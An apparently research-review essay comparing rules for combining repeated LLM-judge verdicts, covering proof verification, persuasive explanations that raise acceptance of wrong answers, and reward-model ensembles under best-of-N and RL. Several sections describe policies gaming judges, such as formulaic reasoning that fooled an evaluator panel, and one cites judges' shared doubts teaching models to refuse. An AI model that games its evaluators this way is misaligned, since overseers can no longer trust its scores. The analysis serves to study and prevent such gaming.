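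Plain justifications multiplied the judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 1.22 and of correct answers by 1.14. By Iyengar's test, that lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which fell from about 54% to 52%. The loss is small because the judges were already accepting more than half of the wrong answers. The lack of a clear rise in d′ also counts against the case for optimism, which assumes that a good rationale reveals merits the judge had missed. d′ should have risen clearly if that were the main effect.

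### Stronger judges and stronger writers

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted plausible explanations. Gemini rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a plausible one. Generic text had almost the same effect, so the content of the explanation seems to have made little difference. Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and its d′ rose by between 0.22 and 0.50. Generic text raised its d′ by 0.29, so the content of the explanations can't account for the whole increase. On a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, Luna became slightly more lenient, rejecting 70.8% of wrong answers with plain justifications, down from 75.0%. The open-source judges' rejection rate fell by an average of 20.3 points in that test.

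Text-only experiments also suggest that the strength of the judge matters. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on an answer with and without the reasoning of the model that wrote it. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23% right. When the same model judged the answers, it accepted 50% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 86% with it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because in another run on the same benchmark the rate rose only from 42% to 49%.

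Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning (8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more correct ones (44%, up from 9%). Its overall accuracy improved because most of the answers were wrong. Sonnet had become stricter but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, since its d′, calculated from these rates, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6.

Tu and colleagues also found that every judge accepted more answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning. Better judges may therefore not make the optimistic rule safe, because the judge also writes the rationales under that rule, and a judge that is better at finding errors may also be better at writing convincing defences.

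### Warnings mostly change how strict the judge is

Cai and colleagues tested whether adding a sentence to the judging prompt could counter the effect of persuasive explanations. They tried five sentences, one at a time, on ten of the judges. Without an added sentence, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 24.4% of those that had one. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive, or asking them to summarise it, changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

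The effects varied a lot between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's. On average, it also raised rejection of correct answers from 11.3% to 14.3%, so d′ hardly changed (from 0.52 to 0.55, calculated from the averages). *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for judges of web agents, where measures that made judges harder to mislead also made them miss more genuine successes.

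### Arguments for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments both for and against an answer, whereas the plausible explanations in JUPE always supported it. The study took 100 commonsense questions from the Social IQA and CommonsenseQA benchmarks and paired each with its official answer and one wrong option. GPT-4o then wrote one rationale for and one against each of the 200 answers. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer is a bedroom. The rationale for this answer is that bedrooms are private, and the rationale against it is that people often share them.

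People and 17 language models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw each answer with no rationale, with one of the two rationales, or with both. The study collected 3,000 new human ratings and 13,600 model ratings, and took the human ratings without rationales from earlier work. These are the averages for the Social IQA questions.

| Raters and answers | No rationale | For | Against | Both |
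|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, right answers | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| People, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| OpenAI models, right answers | 3.98 | 4.25 | 2.28 | 3.38 |
| OpenAI models, wrong answers | 2.26 | 3.14 | 1.52 | 2.42 |
| Other models, right answers | 3.51 | 3.94 | 2.42 | 3.19 |
| Other models, wrong answers | 2.44 | 3.26 | 1.99 | 2.66 |

Favourable rationales raised the wrong answers' ratings by 0.88 points among OpenAI models and 0.82 among the other models. People's ratings rose about half as much, by 0.47. The rises on CommonsenseQA were similar, at 1.03 for OpenAI models, 0.92 for the other models and 0.45 for people. OpenAI models may have favoured rationales written by another OpenAI model, but the other models' ratings rose almost as much.

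Right answers gained less than wrong ones from a favourable rationale, so the gap between their scores narrowed. For OpenAI models, it fell from 1.72 points to 1.11. Part of this is probably a ceiling effect, since a right answer that already scores 4 has little room to rise. People rated right answers lower after reading a case for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make it seem less certain.

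Among OpenAI models, a rationale against a right answer lowered its rating by 1.70 points, about twice as much as a rationale for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating. Showing both rationales didn't restore the original gap, leaving it at 0.96. This is a reason for caution about training schemes in which the judge reads an opposing case, although the rationales here were fixed and neither side could reply to the other.

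An answer can also be plausible without being correct. A wrong option in a commonsense test can be true in unusual circumstances, so a rater who raises its plausibility rating from 2 to 3 after reading a good argument is not necessarily making a mistake. JUPE is better evidence on this point because its wrong answers conflict with the benchmark's reference answers.

### How close this comes to the optimistic rule

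JUPE has 82 persuasive explanations for every answer, so it could come close to measuring the optimistic rule by counting the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts with at least one of the 82. Cai and colleagues report only averages across the explanations, so that share is unknown, but the averages set a lower limit. Judges accepted 72.8% of wrong answers with one of the threat-based versions, so the share accepted with at least one explanation must be at least as high.

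It is probably higher. Han's model gives a rough estimate if we treat the 82 explanations as interchangeable. Even with a very high correlation of 0.8 between verdicts on the same answer, a judge with the average acceptance rates would accept about 87% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones at least once. The gap would be 9 points, compared with 19 when the judges saw no explanation. The researchers plan to release their outputs, which should make it possible to count the actual figure.

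Even the real figure would not measure q, because GPT-5.4 mini wrote these explanations under instructions to support the answer. JUPE shows that convincing defences of wrong answers exist, but a judge asked for an honest assessment might write one in half of its rationales or in almost none.

One of JUPE's smaller experiments comes closer, because six open-source judges wrote their own reasoning before giving a verdict. The four possible verdicts were converted to a scale from 0 to 100. When no explanation was supplied, reasoning first raised the average rating of wrong answers from 55.5 to 61.9 and of correct answers from 68.5 to 74.6, so the judges became more lenient without widening the gap between right and wrong. When the judges gave marks from 0 to 3 instead, reasoning raised the ratings of wrong answers slightly and left those of correct answers almost unchanged. Even when the judges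 reasoned first, outside explanations still added 10 to 12 points to wrong answers in the four-verdict version. The experiment compares averages, so it doesn't show how much verdicts on one answer would vary across several rationales.

The format of the response also matters for training, because a policy usually writes its explanation and answer as one text. When Cai and colleagues merged the two, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points, compared with about 14 when the judge saw them separately. A policy could therefore raise q by explaining its wrong answers well. None of these experiments trained a policy, so they can't show whether one would learn to do this. They may also understate the risk, because GPT-5.4 mini got no feedback on which of its explanations had worked, whereas a policy in training would earn more reward for the ones that did.

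## Benchmark comparisons of ways to combine repeated verdicts

Researchers can also compare the rules by collecting several verdicts on each response in a fixed set, combining them under each rule, and checking which rule's results agree best with human experts. These tests show how each rule handles responses that nobody wrote to exploit it, but they can't show what a policy would learn, because the responses stay fixed.

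### Accepting a solution if any check passes

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the optimistic rule alongside two stricter ones. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning or only helps it reach the right answer more often. Pass@k can't show which, because it checks only the final answer. On one competition problem, for example, an untrained model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

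To exclude such cases, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter judge check each solution's reasoning three times (k = 3). They then counted the reasoning as correct under three separate rules, which required a pass from at least one check (the optimistic rule), from most checks (majority vote) or from all three (the pessimistic rule).

Let a be the probability that one check passes faulty reasoning, and b the probability that one check fails sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues point out that, with n independent checks, the all-correct rule passes faulty reasoning with probability aⁿ, and the any-correct rule fails sound reasoning with probability bⁿ. Both probabilities shrink quickly as n grows, but each rule makes the opposite error more often, which follows from the earlier formulas for q. Here are the results for three checks when a and b are both 0.2.

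| Rule | Faulty reasoning passed | Sound reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any-correct | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Majority-correct | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All-correct | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Wen and colleagues plot their three results as a shaded band, so the chart doesn't give the exact gap between the rules, but it suggests that the main conclusion doesn't depend on which rule is used. On two recent sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one at every number of attempts, up to 1,024. It scored well even when all three checks had to pass.

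The any-correct rule is especially lenient here because a model gets credit for a problem if any one of its attempts passes. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 50 attempts, each attempt is checked three times, and each check has an independent 2% chance of missing the fault. The chance that at least one of the 150 checks passes a faulty attempt is 95%. The chance that at least one faulty attempt passes all three of its checks is about 0.04%.

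The researchers also report that at least one of the three rules gave the right classification in every difficult case they examined. This shows only that the judge's three checks were never all wrong in any of those cases. Whenever the checks disagree, the any-correct rule accepts and the all-correct rule rejects, so one of them must be right.

### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the opposite rule in much more detail. They compared three ways of checking a proof, all of which reject it as soon as one check finds an error:

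- Simple verification gives the whole proof to the judge n times. This is exactly the pessimistic rule.
- Vertical verification divides the proof into chunks of a few lines and asks the judge to examine one chunk in depth at a time.
- Progressive verification starts with the whole proof, then moves to halves, quarters and so on. A proof that fails at one stage goes no further, which saves computation.

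Unlike the pessimistic rule, the vertical and progressive methods give each check a different focus. Some of their benefit could therefore come from closer reading rather than from how they combine verdicts.

The researchers first compared simple verification with majority voting on 300 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Simple verification improved steadily as they added checks, whereas majority voting barely changed the results. They attribute the difference to judges noticing errors only rarely. If a judge spots a particular flaw in 20% of its runs, a majority of nine runs will detect it only 2% of the time, but at least one of the nine will detect it 87% of the time. Simple verification can also reject correct proofs when the judge invents errors. If the judge does so in 2% of runs on a correct proof, simple verification with nine runs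 will wrongly reject that proof 17% of the time.

These are the results for GPT-5-mini with a single check and with progressive verification, which used up to seven checks. The false-positive rate for a single check can be calculated from the other two figures in that column.

| | Single check | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Wrong proofs accepted | about 32% | 15.8% |
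| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so a low value for either pulls it down. GPT-5-mini initially accepted nearly all the correct proofs but also accepted a third of the wrong ones. Making it stricter was therefore likely to raise the score even if it became no better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones.

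The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from strictness alone. These figures imply that d′, which measures how well the judge separates right from wrong, rose from 1.88 to 2.07. With d′ fixed at 1.88, the best possible cutoff would have given a balanced F1 of about 0.83. A stricter cutoff could therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement, and better discrimination for the rest.

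The same logic can favour an optimistic rule when a judge is too strict. In Tu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became too strict when given the reasoning behind the answers, so a more lenient rule would probably raise its balanced F1.

GPT-5-mini already accepts 92.3% of correct proofs, so the optimistic rule could raise that rate by a factor of 1.08 at most. If the rule also raised acceptance of wrong proofs from 32% to more than 35%, a smaller share of the accepted proofs would be correct. That seems likely, because a wrong proof would need only one lenient run to be accepted. Huang and colleagues found more generally that weak and strong judges accepted correct proofs at similar rates and differed mainly in how many wrong ones they caught.

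### Were the objections real?

Progressive verification rejected more of the proofs that human graders had marked as correct. To find out why, Huang and colleagues read a sample of the objections and sorted them into three groups. A critical error was a serious mistake or a skipped step that would be hard to fill in. A minor error was a typo or something easy to fix. An objection was nonsense if the judge had misunderstood the problem or the proof.

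| Judge | Cases reviewed | Critical error | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger judges had found a critical error in 27 of 50 cases and a minor one in another 15. In many cases, the human grader had missed an error and the judge was right to reject the proof. If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, about half of its apparent mistakes on proofs graded correct were not mistakes. However, the team was reviewing the results of its own method, and the samples are small.

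Qwen3-30B-A3B shows the risk of using the pessimistic rule with a weak judge. Nearly all of its objections to these proofs were nonsense, and under the rule a single objection is enough to reject a proof. The benchmark scores partly hide this problem, because a judge gets credit for rejecting a wrong proof even if its objection is mistaken. Progressive verification tended to raise balanced F1 most for weaker models, but they also lost the most correct proofs to wrongful rejection. Some of their gain may have come from mistaken objections to proofs that happened to be wrong.

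Huang and colleagues also used the verifier to guide problem solving. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote a proof, had it checked, and revised it when the verifier found an error. On the six problems from the 2025 IMO, its score rose from 13 out of 42 without verification to 17 with twelve simple checks and 22 with progressive verification. The twelve simple checks used about ten times as many tokens as a direct attempt, and progressive verification used about eight times as many. Only one of the six final proofs in the progressive run earned full marks, so the proofs were still unreliable. On one problem the score fell from 6 to 4.

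### When repeated checks miss the same errors

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides proofs more systematically. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The judge checks each module separately, taking as given any earlier results that the module relies on. A further step, called calibration, determines whether the objections are serious enough to reject the proof. The process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

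In their results, a "positive" is a proof or step that contains an error, which is the opposite of its meaning in the false-positive and true-positive rates above. Recall is therefore the share of real errors that the verifier finds, and precision is the share of its objections that match real errors. Under the pessimistic rule, extra runs can add objections but never remove them, so recall tends to rise and precision tends to fall.

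Extra runs raise recall only if they find errors that earlier runs missed. The hardest test used 16 research-level proofs containing 24 errors that expert referees had identified. A verifier got credit only for describing one of these errors, so a nonsense objection to a flawed proof earned no credit. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the original proofs and 66% when it used the modules. Precision was almost the same, at 76% and 77%. Repeating the module checks raised recall from 66% to 71%, but rereading the original proofs found almost no additional errors.

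There are so few errors that a difference of 12 percentage points is only about three errors. Still, the flat result for the original proofs fits the earlier theory about correlated verdicts. The optimistic rule has a similar limit, because sampling more rationales won't help an unusual solution if none of them explains why it works.

This pattern did not hold on every benchmark. On 200 competition proofs, eight runs by the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the faulty steps with either method, although the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, eight runs missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method.

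### Why majority voting can still work

Majority voting can help judges check mathematics. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked judges to name the first wrong step in a solution or say that every step was correct. Running each judge eight times and taking the most common answer improved every judge they tested. The average F1 score rose from 67.1 to 70.5 for their own judge and from 63.4 to 69.9 for a DeepSeek model of similar size.

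The answer format may explain why this result differs from Huang and colleagues'. Judges that find a real error will often name the same step, while mistaken objections are more likely to be scattered across steps. Suppose three of eight runs return "no errors" for a correct solution, and the other five each flag a different step. A yes/no majority would reject the solution, five votes to three. If the votes are counted by error location, "no errors" wins with three votes, because each flagged step has only one.

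This suggests a compromise between the pessimistic rule and majority voting, in which a proof fails only if two or three runs make the same objection. This would filter out many random mistakes without requiring most runs to notice a flaw, but it would not filter out mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

### Averaging works better for general quality

Many judges assess how good a response is overall, rather than whether it contains an error. Wang and colleagues compared ways of extracting a score from such judges. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one. If it gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 9, the mode, or most likely score, is 7, while the mean is 7.8.

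The mean agreed with human preferences more often than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses without reasoning first, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 84.0% with the mode to 88.0% with the mean. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The mode gave both responses the same score in 17% of the pairs GPT-4o judged, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those pairs. The optimistic and pessimistic rules are also prone to ties.

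Wang and colleagues also tried two pessimistic versions. The first subtracts a penalty from the mean when the judge puts a lot of probability on low scores. It was slightly more accurate than the plain mean on RewardBench, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. The second uses the first percentile of the score distribution, which is close to the minimum, and was less accurate than the mean, at 84.3% and 76.0%. The comparison included no optimistic methods.

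These averages cover the probabilities in a single run, so they are only indirect evidence about averaging over several rationales. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested something closer to that by running each judge with five wordings of the same instructions. They kept the temperature close to zero, so most of the variation came from the wording. They then combined the five scores and measured how closely the result tracked human scores on three datasets.

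| Correlation with human scores | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half of the prompts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, or the average if no score has a majority | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Averaging the scores beat taking the most common score on all three datasets. Requiring more than half of the prompts to agree seems to do even better, but it probably wasn't tested on the same set of cases. On graded scales, only about 59% of cases reached such agreement, and the method appears to leave out the rest, which are likely to be the hardest. The method in the last row includes those cases by using their average score, and it beats plain averaging on only one dataset.

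Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that a judge's average score usually matched human ratings better than its most likely score. They also found that the best way to combine different judges depended on the task and the judges.

### The best rationale may not be the most favourable one

A more defensible way to keep only the best justification is to choose the rationale with the soundest reasoning, whatever its verdict. Liu and colleagues tested something like this with DeepSeek-GRM, their judge that writes new principles for each critique. They sampled 32 critiques per question and trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether each critique had reached the right judgment. They added up the scores from the critiques that this model rated highest. The table shows the judge's overall performance on four sets of benchmark questions.

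| Critiques used | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One random critique | 67.9 |
| All 32 | 71.0 |
| Highest-rated critique only | 71.5 |
| Highest-rated 8 | 72.7 |
| Highest-rated 16 | 72.8 |

Using only the highest-rated critique worked slightly better than adding up all 32, which gives some support to the idea that one good rationale can outweigh many poor ones. Adding up the best 8 or 16 worked better still, probably because the second model's ratings also contain errors.

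The difference from the optimistic rule is easiest to see in symbols. Let g(y, z) be an estimate of how sound rationale z is as an assessment of response y. The optimistic rule gives the highest v(y, z), whereas a quality filter that keeps one rationale gives the score

v(y, z\*), where z\* is the rationale with the highest g(y, z).

The two scores agree only if the rationale that looks soundest also gives the most favourable verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' line problem, where the intercept is wrong, the optimistic rule would keep a rationale that accepted the answer because the method was standard, while a good quality filter would keep one that redid the subtraction.

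A quality filter might also separate an unusual correct answer from a defensible wrong one with the same q, which no rule for combining verdicts can do. It would succeed if the rationales for the correct answer contain a valid argument and those for the wrong one don't. The filter needs outside information to learn the difference, which Liu and colleagues provided by training the second model on questions with known answers.

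An earlier experiment in the same work suggests that this information matters a great deal. Gemma-2-27B judged difficult chat responses with 59.1% accuracy without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles the researchers had selected because they led to the right judgment. For GPT-4o, self-written principles made almost no difference (75.9%, compared with 76.1% without any), but selected ones raised accuracy to 77.8%.

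These tests used fixed responses. During training, a policy could learn to write wrong answers whose favourable critiques also pass the filter. Fooling both models should be harder than finding one favourable verdict, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why proofs and preferences call for different rules

An objection to a proof is often a narrow claim that is easy to check. In one of Barkallah and colleagues' examples, a proof first showed that a set of numbers can't contain both d and −d. A later step took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The verifier objected that the second statement is stronger than the first. The set {1, −2} confirms this, because it satisfies the first statement but not the second.

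Confirming that a whole proof is correct takes longer than checking one objection, and a run that approves may have overlooked the problem. So when one run objects and seven approve, it makes sense to examine the objection instead of counting votes.

This argument depends on how good the objections are. Kong and colleagues were more critical of a strong judge than Huang and colleagues were, attributing nearly all of GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness. The disagreement may be partly about standards, since one grader can treat a skipped step as a serious gap while another accepts it as a normal convention. Barkallah and colleagues' calibration step addresses this by letting the user specify how strict the final verdict should be.

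A single objection is much less decisive when people are judging style or helpfulness. One reader may find a reply too long while another values the detail, and neither is wrong. Averaging their verdicts is therefore fairer than keeping only the harshest or the kindest.

Proof benchmarks count a proof as correct only if every step is correct, which favours a rule that scores a proof by its worst fault. Preference benchmarks usually compare the judge with a typical or average human opinion, which favours the mean. Neither kind of benchmark naturally favours the optimistic rule.

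The optimistic rule should do best on questions where one valid argument in favour is enough. For example, a judge may have to decide whether 1/√2 matches a reference answer of √2/2. Multiplying the top and bottom by √2 proves that it does, even if this step is missing from several other rationales. The judge would still have to check that the conversion is valid, since an invalid one could make a wrong answer appear to match. None of these benchmark studies tests the rule separately on such questions, so the size of its advantage there is unknown.

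## Experiments with groups of judges under search and training

Picking the best-scoring response out of many, or training a policy on the scores, favours responses that the judges overrate. Fixed benchmarks don't test for this, because their responses weren't chosen or trained to score well. Researchers have mostly studied the problem with groups of judges, where each judge contributes one score, much as each rationale does under the optimistic rule. Most of these judges are reward models, which write no rationales. None of the experiments used the highest score in the group to select responses or train a policy, so their results for the mean and the minimum are only indirect evidence about the optimistic rule.

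### When one judge overestimates

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and defined the true quality of every response. Its preferences served as training data for groups of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In one version the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. They combined the five scores in three ways:

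- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores
- an uncertainty-penalised score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five

They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the combined score, using either best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt or 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Under best-of-N, all three groups beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell as N grew under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a decline only when the researchers added a small penalty (0.01) for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

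Coste and colleagues explain that one ensemble member that overestimates a response can corrupt the mean score, whereas the minimum, or worst-case, score is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate. Suppose a poor response deserves 2 out of 10 and the judges give it 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The minimum is 2, the mean is 3 and the maximum is 7. A policy that fools one judge in five raises its score by a fifth of that judge's error under the mean and by all of it under the maximum. The maximum is safe only if no judge overestimates, which is the soundness condition again.

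The maximum works best for the opposite error, when a judge underrates a response. If four of five judges correctly give a good response 7 and the fifth gives it 2, the maximum is still 7, while the mean is 6 and the minimum is 2. But as training continues, a policy produces more responses that judges overrate and fewer that they underrate.

The spread of scores during training fits this account. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-penalised score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) likewise describes policies trained on a mean as quickly finding responses that fool some members of the ensemble but not all. Training on the maximum would strengthen the incentive to find such responses, because fooling one member would be enough to get a high score.

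A policy would also tend to pick the judge that is easiest to fool. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a policy that earns two rewards, one for the main goal and one for an easier secondary goal, under rules that treat the two symmetrically. In a worked example, the true reward first rises and then falls towards 0.19 as the policy settles on the easier goal, although another action would have earned 0.83. One condition for this result is that succeeding at one goal must earn a higher reward than failing at both, which is true of the mean and the maximum but not the minimum.

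Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to sampling several rationales from one judge, in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They attached three scoring heads to one shared language model and trained a policy on the lowest of the three scores. The true score held up about as well as with three separate reward models, and better than with a single one. Using the lowest score can therefore help even when the scores come from largely the same model. However, the heads differed because of their training, whereas rationales from one judge differ only through random sampling.

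### Errors that every judge shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, to compare groups whose members had different pretraining with groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In a best-of-N test on summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with a group whose members had different pretraining.

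Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score generally did worse than the other rules and that the mean was usually at or near the top, though the differences were small. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' preference for caution, perhaps because the individual judges differed in quality. Coste and colleagues' main tests used tiny reward models and often noisy labels, and Eisenstein and colleagues also found that cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller models on the Reddit task. Caution probably helps most when each judge makes large errors of its own.

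No rule helped when every member made the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several cases from reinforcement learning:

- When they trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- When they trained for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post.
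- When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had learned slightly different things from the data, but training moved the policy towards unusual responses on which they all made the same errors. When all the judges give a response the same score, every rule for combining scores returns that score, so shared errors affect every rule equally. Errors made by only some judges do the most damage when the rule takes the maximum. Rationales from one judge come from the same weights and training data, so they probably share more errors than these reward models did.

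Judges can also share a tendency to reject good work. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that using a jury doesn't prevent this. The optimistic rule would help only if at least one judge, or one rationale, was free of the doubt.

### How many independent judges a group is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is then

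σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

This equals the variance from a smaller number of fully independent judges, called the effective number:

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

In one of their audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges, and at that level even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 1.8.

Taking the maximum of the judges' scores gains less from the same group than taking the mean. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large for every response, four judges with this correlation are worth about 1.3 independent judges under either the maximum or the minimum. In this case, the maximum is only slightly worse than the mean at ranking two ordinary responses. It is much worse when some responses get more variable scores than others, or when search selects the responses with the largest errors.

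Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Each score is the response's true quality plus that judge's error. If the true quality of a response were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical, even if that amount varied between responses. For example, if four judges all give a long answer 8 and a short answer 6, the long answer may be two points better, or all four judges may be giving it two extra points for its length. The judges agree completely in both cases, so a developer can't treat unanimous rationales as proof that a judge is right.

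They also compared several rules for choosing among 32 responses to each of 120 grade-school maths problems, using five judges. The chosen response was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean score, 10.8% with the minimum and 7.5% with the best single judge. Only 3% of all the responses were correct, so the test had little power to separate the rules, and neither difference from the mean was statistically clear. However, the best single judge overstated the quality of its choices more than the mean did.

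Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of judges n increases, a trained policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average opinion of the population the judges come from. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the judges are drawn independently and that the policy optimally balances their mean score against a penalty for drift. If the population's average opinion is unbiased, the policy does as well as one trained on the true reward. If it is biased, adding judges only makes the policy follow the bias more closely.

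Applied to rationales from one judge, the theorem suggests that the mean rule trains a policy towards the judge's average verdict, which is q for yes/no verdicts. With enough rationales, the optimistic rule, which takes the maximum, accepts every response with q above zero. Each additional rationale would therefore bring it closer to training the policy on whether the judge could ever be persuaded.

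Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that these errors matter more when the penalty for drift is weak, because of the exponential weighting described earlier. With a penalty of 0.1, an overestimate of 0.5 multiplies a response's weight in the trained policy by about 148 before rescaling.

### Four evaluators that training still fooled

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested whether a panel of language models could resist exploitation by a policy over a long training run. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved grade-school maths problems. Four evaluators were given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" One was the policy itself, and the others were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability they assigned to "Yes".

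Using a panel of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still improved at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had learned formulaic patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

The panel averaged the logarithms of its evaluators' probabilities, which was already stricter than taking an ordinary mean. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. One firm objection could therefore lower the reward a great deal, yet the policy still found answers that fooled the panel. The highest of the four probabilities can never be lower than this average, so those answers would have scored at least as well under the maximum.

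These evaluators gave a probability without writing rationales, and three of them came from different model families. A single judge that writes rationales might therefore be easier to fool.

Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers helped far more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through extended training. With 1%, it fell only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, since a known answer provides information about shared errors that no number of additional evaluators can.

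### Search finds the answers that judges overrate

Selecting among responses can exploit a judge without any training. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a small set of unit tests. They then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the program was correct. A weak model's accuracy under this procedure cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For some models, that limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o with any amount of resampling.

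They also found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew. Each attempt is independent, but models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

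Resampling rationales has the same problem. Suppose half of a set of answers are correct and have q = 0.9, the other half are wrong and have q = 0.3, and a developer reruns the judge on each answer until it accepts. Of the answers accepted on the first rationale, 75% are correct. This falls to 30% for those first accepted on the second rationale and 6% for those first accepted on the third. The judge accepts most of the correct answers on the first rationale, so late acceptances are mainly wrong answers. Late acceptances would be more reliable if many of the correct answers were unusual and had a low q.

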